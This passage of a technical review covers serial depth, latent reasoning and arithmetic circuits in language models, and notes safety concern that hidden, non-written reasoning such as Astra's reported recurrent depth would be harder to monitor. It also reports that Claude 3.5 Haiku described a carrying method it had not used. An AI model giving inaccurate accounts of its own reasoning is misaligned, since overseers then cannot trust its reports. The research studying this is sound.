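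Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the number of layers across open models, with a few exceptions. One is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs two long normalisation procedures in every layer, adding 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 operations to the count. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it plainly can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that counting these operations is a flaw in their measure.

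Depth has also grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by their count, and depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Reasoning traces grew from a few sentences to thousands of tokens in less time than that. Most of the extra serial computation in open reasoning models must therefore have gone through written tokens. This fits the external-procedure view, but it doesn't show what those tokens contributed.

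### The case of Astra

This pattern may be changing. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (September 2026) described reports that part of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development yet for AI safety.

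Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives only a relative depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That would equal years of growth in depth at the usual rate, but it would still be small compared with the serial computation that a thousand-token trace adds.

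### Serial work without text

Some designs let the model carry more than a single token from one stage of the work to the next. They pass on hidden states, the model's internal lists of numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how most of them affect opaque serial depth, and Sheffield and colleagues cover looped transformers:

| Design | What the model carries forward unwritten | Opaque serial depth |
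|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Results from lower layers, for use only in higher ones | Grows like L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | A running state, updated at every token | Grows at most like (L + T) log D |
| Looped transformer | The output of the layers, which goes through them again | One pass times the number of loops |
| Continuous latent thought | The top layer's output, which takes the place of the next token | One pass times the number of latent steps |
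| Text diffusion | Numbers that accompany successive drafts | One pass if the drafts and numbers are readable, otherwise one pass times the number of drafts |

With recurrent layers, serial depth can grow in proportion to the number of tokens rather than to its logarithm, so a long text could allow a very long hidden computation. Some popular recurrent designs don't allow this. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba's state updates can be computed in parallel with equivalent results. Its depth is therefore only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's, even though developers usually run it one token at a time.

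Sixty layers run twice have the same depth as 120 layers run once, so a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. But a developer can add loops without adding weights. Continuous latent thought can add the most depth. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps would make the opaque depth a thousand times that of one pass.

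These designs make the consolidation and external-procedure views harder to distinguish. A looped or latent-thought model could run a general algorithm for many steps without writing anything, as a supporter of consolidation might expect. But the algorithm would have the same parts as written addition. The model would repeatedly apply a step rule in its weights to a stored state, which would be a list of numbers instead of a line of text.

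### Drafts in DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, fills a canvas with random tokens and then revises all of them at once, up to 48 times. With each draft, it also passes on a list of numbers for every position, which blends the internal representations of the tokens it considers likely there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. The bound is 608,016 if these lists are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model, and 23,571 if they are readable, or 1.1 times. The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

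To choose between the two figures, Engels and colleagues cut the extra numbers down to a few likely tokens per position. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% didn't lower the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even after the first revision, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a final token no more than ten positions away. Most of what the model passed on was therefore guesses at the final text, which supports the lower figure, though counting resemblances that far away is fairly generous.

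The comparison also shows how rough such bounds are. The bound is 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model, a mixture-of-experts design that uses only some of its weights for each token, but 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones, after the same program gave a low figure for one of them, but that model had only 28 layers.

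The model's procedure isn't obvious even when its drafts are readable. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the calculation depended on a digit that appeared only in a draft. Another prompt asked for the number of squares between 400 and 800 and told the model to put the answer before the reasoning. The model first guessed 9, filled in its reasoning, then went back and changed the answer to 8. An ordinary left-to-right model would have had to commit to an answer before writing any reasoning. These are individual cases, and the model sometimes got stuck on an early mistake.

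### Latent steps against written ones

Hidden states can hold many results at once, whereas a token holds one. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare the two by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, arranged in levels so that each calculation uses results from earlier levels. If a model writes one calculation per token, as in Li and colleagues' circuit proof, the length of its trace grows with the total number of calculations. A latent-thought or looped model can do all the calculations on a level together, so its number of iterations grows only with the number of levels. For example, combining 1,024 rearrangements in pairs would take 1,023 written tokens but ten latent iterations.

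Xu and Sato prove, under standard assumptions about complexity classes, that latent models have an advantage when the number of steps grows as a power of log n. The advantage requires a hidden state wide enough to hold a whole level of results, and the proof allows a different network for each input length. A real model has a fixed width, which limits how much it can compute in parallel.

Written traces have an advantage in estimation because a model normally chooses its tokens partly at random. It can therefore estimate a quantity, such as the number of ways to colour a graph, by sampling. For some of these problems, the deterministic latent models in the comparison cannot count exactly. The advantage comes from the random choices, not from putting the results in words.

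Experiments have yet to show the parallel advantage clearly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained two small language models with Coconut and with CODI, a similar method. Each model could use six latent tokens to reason. On two sets of logic puzzles, stopping the latent reasoning early almost never changed the answer, even when no latent tokens remained. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut explored many paths in parallel on these puzzles. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer with or without latent tokens, using the tokens gave almost no gain on the puzzles, so the earlier gains had probably come from the training.

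The models did need their latent tokens for arithmetic word problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each latent token into the ten closest entries in the model's vocabulary. For a question about the total time spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order among the top entries, as they would in a written solution. At best, the researchers recovered the complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers. They also tested possible steps without using the known solution, by altering the question and checking that the latent tokens changed to match. They found a verified solution this way for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

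These small models therefore seem to follow much the same steps that they would otherwise write down. This is unsurprising, because both methods teach latent reasoning from written solutions. A model that learned it from rewards alone might develop something quite different. In the models that could use either kind of reasoning, written reasoning was more accurate on the word problems by 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points. But it also used more serial computation, since written solutions in similar models ran to nearly 30 tokens, compared with six latent ones.

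## Training experiments on learning procedures from steps and absorbing them into weights

Training may fail to find the weights for a method even when the model could easily represent it. Written steps give a model more serial computation when it runs, and they could also help during training by showing it how to divide a problem into parts. A model that needed the steps only for training could later drop them and answer directly.

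### Eight bits out of thirty

The standard example is hidden parity. Each training example is a random string of 30 bits with a label, which is 1 if eight particular positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't given these positions, and there are 5,852,925 ways to choose them.

A single forward pass could compute the label, because telling odd from even is in TC0. A few dozen examples are almost always enough to identify the right choice, since each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, mention that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can then find it quickly.

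But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces the average error. In hidden parity, the error gives almost no indication of that direction, because it doesn't fall until all eight positions are right. A guess with seven right matches the label on half of all random strings, the same as a guess with none right.

Now suppose the training examples include intermediate results. If the eight bits that count are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, taking them in pairs gives the parities 1, 0, 0 and 1. Pairing those parities gives 1 and 1, and the parity of that last pair is 0, so the number of 1s is even. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 operations on two bits each. To learn the first operation, the learner has to find the two bits out of 30 whose parity always equals the first intermediate result, and there are 435 possible pairs. Later operations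 can also use earlier results, which raises the number of pairs to 630 for the last one. In total there are 3,710 pairs to consider, instead of 5.9 million sets of eight.

Gradient descent can find these pairs because each correct pair can be detected independently of the others. Over 10,000 examples, a correct pair matches its label every time, while a wrong pair matches about 5,000 times, give or take a couple of hundred.

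### Who supplies the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved a version of this for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and revise a running state. Their task is to compute the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string. A simple recurrent network can learn it in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with the string's length, if training supplies every intermediate parity and feeds the correct earlier ones back in at each step (teacher forcing). Without the intermediate parities, the number of updates grows exponentially.

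The exponential part of the result applies to gradient descent that averages over all the data at each update. Wies and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that gradient descent using a few examples per update can learn parity efficiently, but only from elaborate, specially prepared starting weights.

The positive result extends to every problem in P, provided that training supplies the value of every gate in a circuit that solves the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned from answers alone by any efficient method. The limitation is that whoever prepares the training data must already have a circuit that solves the problem.

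Wies and colleagues then tested transformers as large as BERT-base, an early language model from Google, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. The transformers learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate parities, but made no progress on it without them, even after more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing, it can learn any hidden parity in a single update. However, they built much of the solution into the network. A fixed function computes the parity of two bits, and attention depends only on position, so training only has to choose which two positions to read at each step. The network learns which positions to combine for one hidden set at one input length, which is much narrower than a general algorithm.

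They also studied training without teacher forcing, in which the network builds on its own earlier steps, so early mistakes spoil later steps. To prevent this, they run extra, unlabelled strings through the network as a check and blank out everything that depends on a step it hasn't learned yet. The network then learns one level of the tree per update, so eight bits take three updates. They still train the network by comparing every step with the correct one.

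In experiments with 64-bit strings where 32 of the bits determined the answer, the network learned the task both with teacher forcing and with the consistency check. A third version, which built on its own steps without the check, improved on some of the steps but never on the final answer. A fourth version got feedback only on the final answer. It ran 31 times in a row, which gave it as many serial steps as the problem needs, but it learned nothing. Using several layers instead of repeated runs didn't help either. The extra computation was useless here without feedback on intermediate results.

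### Problems with no partial clues

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried to identify more generally which problems need this help. They define a problem's globality as the smallest number of input tokens that give any clue to the answer, once the learner knows how often each token occurs. The hidden parity of eight bits has a globality of eight, because any seven of them give no clue. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality stays fixed as the input grows.

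Abbe and colleagues' example is a puzzle about rings. The prompt lists the links between 2n points, which form either one large ring or two rings of n points each, and the model must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases. A model with 10 million weights couldn't learn the puzzle for n = 7 or more within 100,000 updates, even with 512 new examples in each update. Learning time also rose steeply with n for models with 25 and 85 million weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that learning fails, but only for a variant with three rings and under technical assumptions, so the general claim is still a conjecture.

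Abbe and colleagues also prove that a transformer fails if it can write text of any length but gets no feedback on what it writes. Their proof applies to networks that start from random weights, so it need not contradict the results of R1-Zero, whose reasoning improved greatly although nothing rewarded its individual steps. R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, including worked solutions. That text probably provided the supervision that the theorems require, and reinforcement learning could then select and extend steps that the model had already learned.

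Both problems become easy when the model is trained on the intermediate steps. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new result depends on only two earlier tokens. For the rings, the model can start at one marked point and write down each point it reaches. A transformer learned to do this easily, even as the rings grew.

### Learning one rule and using it many times

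Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples a learner needs when the same rule produces every token of a trace, in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. The learner knows a set of possible rules, one of which is correct, and has to predict the answer after T steps. It trains either on questions and answers alone or on full traces.

| What is known about the possible rules | Examples needed, answers only | Examples needed, full traces |
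|---|---|---|
| There are N of them | About log N | About log N |
| Their VC dimension is D | Up to about T × D | About D × log T |

The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Ignoring constant factors, if D = 10 and T = 1,000, a learner might need 10,000 examples with answers alone but only about 100 with full traces. The 10,000 figure is a worst case. For some sets of rules, including any small finite set, answers alone are nearly as informative as full traces.

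Traces reduce the number of training examples needed because a trace of T steps contains T applications of the same rule, while an answer contains only the result of applying it T times. If the rule could change from step to step, the number of training examples needed would grow in proportion to T even with full traces.

The difference in computing time is larger. A learner given full traces can treat every step as a separate example, so finding a rule that fits is no harder than learning to predict one token. Learning from answers alone can be infeasible even for very simple rules. Joshi and colleagues prove this for a rule that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and writes 1 if the sum is high enough. The proof assumes that certain circuits are hard to learn, which follows from standard assumptions in cryptography.

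They also construct a set of rules that can run any Turing machine by writing out its steps. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the machine's program and hardly at all on how long it runs. A network that represents the whole computation as a circuit must learn separate parts for each stage, so the number of examples it needs grows with the running time.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for the external-procedure view. A short program that runs for a long time is easy to learn as a step rule but hard to learn as a complete mapping from questions to answers. But the result assumes error-free traces from a single rule, a fixed number of steps, and test questions of the same kind as the training questions. It gives no guarantee on longer problems and measures only whether the final answer is correct. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via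 Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework but counts a single wrong token anywhere in the trace as failure.

### Rules that depend on the number of steps

A transformer uses the same weights for every token, but it can still learn rules that depend on how far along it is, because it can read everything it has generated so far.

Abbe and colleagues saw this happen with the ring puzzle. Every puzzle had 24 points, but the traces always took six steps from the starting point in training and twelve in the test. The model soon became perfect on six-step traces but failed on twelve-step ones. Each step was the same operation, finding the next point along the ring, but the model had learned it only as part of a six-step sequence.

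Their solution was an "inductive scratchpad", which stops the model from reading most of its own trace. It masks every state except the latest, so the model sees only that state and the question, and it renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. This puts the model in much the same situation as Turing's worker, who forgets everything except the note and the tape. With this change, models trained on six-step traces could follow twelve-step ones.

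The same method extended parity from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55 in testing. For addition, one version went from 10 digits to 18, with random spaces inserted between the digits, and another went from 4 digits to 26, with random tokens added to the input. Other methods had extended addition from 10 digits to 12, for example, or from 40 to 65, but the results are hard to compare because the models differed in size and input format.

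These gains in length generalization are real, but they all have limits, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. The researchers also chose the state, wrote out the correct steps and decided what the model could look at. So the generality came partly from the format, which removed clues that could have led the model to learn something narrower. Training on complete, correct traces had not been enough to produce it.

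### When generalization arrives

While the parity results concern whether a network can learn at all, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) examines when it learns. It studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones much later, often suddenly.

Pengmei and colleagues invented 1,000 entities with attributes such as height, and a second set of facts that link entities to each other. A 12-layer transformer learned all the individual facts. It was also trained on questions that combined several facts, but these covered only 900 of the entities. The test questions were about the other 100, so the model had learned every fact it needed but had not been trained to combine them. One copy of the model was trained to write the relevant facts before answering, and another to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy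 on the test questions when training included 12.6 combined questions for every individual fact, with partial credit for sorting.

| Task | With steps | Without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities | 83% | 4% |
| Follow two links in a row | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

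Both copies scored 100% on every task for entities that had appeared in combined questions during training, so the two ways of training look equally good on those scores alone.

The comparison result is evidence that weights can hold a method that generalizes to new cases. A model that answered without intermediate steps could pick the tallest of three people it had never compared. The task suits a single forward pass because the model can look up all three heights at the same time.

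Following two links, for example to find the city where Alice's employer has its headquarters, is different because the second lookup depends on the first. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that writing steps expands what a transformer can express. But two lookups should fit easily into twelve layers, so a likelier explanation is that the weights store facts in particular layers. To answer in one pass, the model must find the employer in its lower layers and then the city in its higher ones. For the 100 test entities, training never required any fact to be available in those higher layers. Once the model has written the employer's name, the second lookup is a question about a single fact, which the model has practised answering.

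On this explanation, the weights lack a general ability to use one retrieved fact to look up another. The number of layers does not rule out this ability. Pengmei and colleagues note that earlier researchers also found that transformers struggle to generalize on combined facts. With written steps, their own model learned to follow links for new entities within 3,000 updates.

Sorting took much longer. Pengmei and colleagues fitted each learning curve with

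accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))).

Here t is the number of updates, L is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, k is its steepness, and t₀ is the point at which it reaches half of L. For models that wrote steps, t₀ for three entities was 86,000 updates when training included 3.6 combined questions per fact and 55,000 when it included 12.6. For five entities, the figures were 200,000 and 118,000. No run was longer than 200,000 updates, so in the slower five-entity case the model had reached only about half of L by the end, and the value of 74% for L is an extrapolation.

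Pengmei and colleagues compare written steps to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering its energy barrier. The comparison fits the tasks that both models could learn, where the model with steps generalized earlier and ended up more accurate. But the formula describes the shape of the curves without explaining it, and no separate measurement shows that a barrier exists.

Written steps didn't help with the task in the last row of the table, which was to find the one entity that meets several conditions. The model listed the candidates for each condition and then had to choose the one on every list. Its written intermediate results were 93% correct for two conditions and 84% for three, yet it almost never chose the right entity. Several other formats for the steps didn't help either. The trace contained the information the model needed, but the model hadn't learned a step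 rule for using it.

Partway through training on comparison and sorting, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong or incomplete trace. Later, their traces and answers came to agree. The models thus learned a shortcut before they learned the written procedure. A simple account of consolidation would predict the reverse, with the model first relying on written steps and then learning to do without them. However, this measure only counts mismatches between traces and answers, so it can't show whether the final models got their answers from their traces.

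### A search method learned without written steps

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a general method forming inside the weights. The model reads a starting point, a goal and a list of one-way links between points, and must immediately name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the model must look to avoid a dead end.

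Randomly generated networks rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, so models trained on them did badly on harder cases. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which every distance from 1 to 20 steps was equally common and the obvious shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on new networks of up to 41 points, including ones generated in other ways.

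To find out how it did this, the researchers changed individual attention weights and parts of the input and traced which changes affected the answer. They found that the model searches from every point at once. For each point, it stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that connect. If the set for point 1 contains point 3 and the set for point 3 contains point 5, the model adds 5 to the set for point 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, just as it does when a network combines rearrangements in pairs. This method accounted for 92% to 99% of the test cases at each distance, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network.

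Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of heuristics in the weights for short sums. Here the weights contain something much closer to an algorithm, learned from training on answers alone. The consolidation view predicts this result when training data is varied enough and heuristics don't work well.

The method didn't work far beyond its training range, though. A model trained on distances of up to 12 steps was 99% accurate at 13 steps, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16. From 17 steps on, it did no better than guessing between two directions. Six layers of doubling could in principle reach 64 steps, but the model often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because its training problems never required larger ones.

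Learning also got harder as the networks gained more points. Among eight-layer models trained from 14 random starts for each maximum network size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as that size rose to 50 points. Saparov and colleagues also compared models with between 0.9 million and 60 million weights on networks of up to 31 points. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner but showed no clear advantage in getting past it. The researchers got similar results when they wrote each link as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". They accept that much larger models might behave differently.

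Next, they let the model write out its steps, in one version as a depth-first search that visited one point at a time and went back whenever it reached a dead end. Three layers were now enough for networks of every size they tried, which fits the theory that writing replaces depth. But larger networks were still harder to learn, and larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. A second format, which alternated between choosing a visited point and finding a new neighbour for it, had the same problem.

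This makes sense because at each step the model has to find the current point's links in a long, shuffled list, check which neighbours it has already visited and, at a dead end, work out how far to go back. The written search is a general procedure, but each step requires a lot of searching through text, which gets harder as the text gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku models had a similar problem with long traces.

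### Teaching aid or permanent need

Saparov and colleagues' model learned to look 20 steps ahead without any written steps to imitate, while Abbe and colleagues' model with 10 million weights couldn't learn ring puzzles with n = 7 in the training time they allowed. The mix of training examples is a likely reason for the difference. Saparov and colleagues included many problems that needed only one or two steps of lookahead. A network could learn those first, then merge their results to solve problems that needed three or four. Ring puzzles of a given size, however, are all equally hard and give no partial clues. If this explanation is right, a graded set of problems can partly replace written steps, because it also rewards the intermediate results separately.

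This favours the view that steps are a teaching aid. On this view, gradient descent needs a signal for each part of the method, but after training all the parts could run in one forward pass. The parity theorems don't rule this out. The seven operations form a tree only three levels deep, so even a small transformer could do them in consecutive layers once it had learned which bits to read. However, the models that learned parity from steps still computed the steps when tested. The experiments therefore show that steps help a model learn parity, but not whether it could later stop using them.

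Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent-reasoning models provide a more direct test because they learned from written solutions. On logic puzzles, the models hardly needed even their latent steps, so the written solutions were useful at most for training. They still needed those steps on arithmetic word problems, even though the training method was the same.

Li and colleagues' experiment on rearranging five objects is evidence that the need for a trace can be permanent. Models that couldn't read back their partial results failed, despite receiving the same teaching as the models that wrote a trace. Addition modulo 7, however, didn't require a trace at moderate lengths. We would expect this pattern if teaching is enough for problems that a model can solve in parallel in one forward pass, while long serial problems also require somewhere to store intermediate results.

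A method that moves into the weights has to fit into a fixed number of layers. The search model could at best double its reach with each layer, and in practice it failed just a few steps beyond its training range. A trace lets a model continue for as long as its step rule stays reliable. In Abbe and colleagues' work, that was up to 26 digits after training on four. The written methods therefore also had a limit, but they extended further relative to their training.

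The number of training examples needed probably matters as much as depth. Putting one search method into the weights took 883 million examples, balanced so that shortcuts would not work. Common operations such as short sums and single lookups appear often enough in a language model's training data that absorbing them could be worthwhile, but most longer procedures will never appear that often. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that such procedures are much easier to learn as a reusable step, at least when the learner is trained on full traces.

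All the networks in these experiments were small, with not much more than 100 million weights, and except in the latent-reasoning study they learned each task from random weights. A large language model starts a new task with many skills, such as copying, looking things up and comparing, so it may need far fewer examples to absorb a procedure, or far fewer steps to carry one out. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which kinds of problem need steps than about how large a problem a leading model can now solve without them.

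## What circuit studies find inside trained models

Training experiments show what small networks can learn from carefully prepared examples. To find out which methods a language model has learned from ordinary text, researchers have to look inside it. They usually search for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. The main components are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward neurons, which transform the information at a single position.

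### How researchers find a circuit

Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's answer by replacing its activation with one from a different problem. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one sum, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68 but overwrote one component's activation with the saved one. If this lowers the model's score for 158, the correct answer, or raises its score for 38, the answer to the first problem, the component carries information the answer depends on. If nothing changes, the component probably doesn't matter here, although another one may have compensated for it.

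Ablation takes a component out altogether by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. The average keeps whatever all the sums have in common and removes only what is specific to this one. To check a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(model) − S(nothing)).

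Here S is the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. S(circuit) is measured with only the circuit intact, S(nothing) with every component averaged, and S(model) on the whole model. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations.

So these circuits account for 96% of the model's performance only in a rather narrow sense. Nikankin and colleagues used only sums that the model got right, and S can be close to 1 even when a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the correct one. A high figure also shows only which parts of the model do the computation, without explaining how they do it.

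### 226 − 68, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, and every number was a single token.

When Llama 3 8B is given 226 − 68, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then process them there. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations can recover the answer only from about layer 16 of 32 onward. The neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24.

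Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first number is even, as 226 is. That isn't enough to narrow down the answer, but a later neuron could combine it with the fact that 68 is also even and raise the scores of even answers. Nikankin and colleagues call neurons that respond to only one number indirect heuristics, and those that raise the scores of particular answers direct heuristics.

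About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to get the arithmetic right. The set differs between operations, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation into types of heuristic, such as "the result lies in this range" or "the first number is even". They identified the types by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the type's by more than 60%, so the 91% includes some loose fits.

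Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums they should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. In the intact model, more heuristics applied on average to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less. The model therefore seems to fail because its heuristics are weak or patchy, rather than because it has none for the sum.

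On the consolidation view, an algorithm should eventually replace such rules. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training updates, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at 143,000, and found the same kind of mechanism throughout. The finished model's heuristics appeared gradually, and the ones already present at each stage accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at that stage. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

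This is fairly strong evidence against consolidation for short sums in one model. But heuristics work best on short sums, so training put little pressure on the model to replace them. The model also read each number as a single token, which hides the digits that column addition needs, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a small model, trained only on six-digit addition, that learned a method the researchers could work out as an algorithm. They copied its weights into a larger network and trained that mostly on subtraction, and the network used the addition circuits for both operations. A transformer can therefore learn such a method when it is trained on nothing else, but a model trained on internet text may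 not.

### Addition on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found much tidier structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and concluded that the models represent each number by combining its position on a straight line, along which numbers increase, with its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle works like a clock dial, so a number's position on the ten-step circle gives its last digit, and its position on the two-step circle gives whether it is odd or even.

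Adding two numbers then means turning each dial by the second number. An invented example, 47 + 38, looks like this:

| Positions on the dial | 47 points to | 38 points to | The sum points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 |

The largest dial would be enough if the network could read it exactly. In a noisy network, that dial might show only that the sum is around 85, while the smaller dials determine the last digit. The straight line can distinguish 85 from 185, which look the same on every dial.

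In the network, a number a has the position cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) on a dial with T positions. Four dials need eight such values, and the straight line adds a ninth. Trigonometry provides a way to turn the dial:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

To test whether GPT-J uses these nine values, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in a reconstruction made from them alone. At the layer where it worked best, the reconstruction raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a nine-term polynomial. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the dials for the sum, and later layers turn those into an answer.

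The researchers couldn't find out how layers 14 to 18 combine the two sets of dials, so the formula above is their hypothesis. They say the dial method may be one of several that the models use together. The dials for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. For some other tasks, such as dividing by five, the nine values captured less than a generic statistical summary did.

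### Rules or an algorithm

The two accounts may describe the same neurons, although they sound incompatible. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found a few attention heads that move information about the numbers, and later feed-forward layers that do the arithmetic. A neuron that reads the ten-position dial responds to sums with certain last digits, and one that reads the largest dial responds to a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics. They regard repeating patterns like the last-digit one, which earlier researchers had also reported, as only part of the mechanism.

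The disagreement depends on what layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J compute, which nobody has explained. If they multiply sines and cosines, one rule covers all 10,000 sums. If many neurons each give roughly the right result for some of the sums, the dials are only the format for a bag of heuristics. Removing neurons can't settle this, because even if the model used one rule, removing the neurons that read one part of a dial would mainly harm the sums that land there. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong, so it doesn't carry out either method very well.

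Even a perfect dial method wouldn't be a general algorithm, because its largest dial has only 100 positions and GPT-J has no single token for numbers above 361. But it would show that ordinary training can compress thousands of cases into one scheme, and the consolidation view depends on this happening on a larger scale.

### Addition, facts and rhymes in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable idea. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested these links by changing the features in Haiku itself. They say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published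 examples come from these successes.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at the same time. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the 1, not the method it had used.

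The precise path relies on a memorised table for adding single digits, which the model also uses in many other places. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, a sum whose last digits are again 9 and 6. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model to answer 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3, other features use the 9 as an intermediate result to compute 27.

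The table generalises across contexts but not across sizes, so it still can't add twenty-digit numbers in one pass. However, written column addition needs this kind of memorised step rule, and a model that can apply it wherever a sum comes up already has much of what the written method requires.

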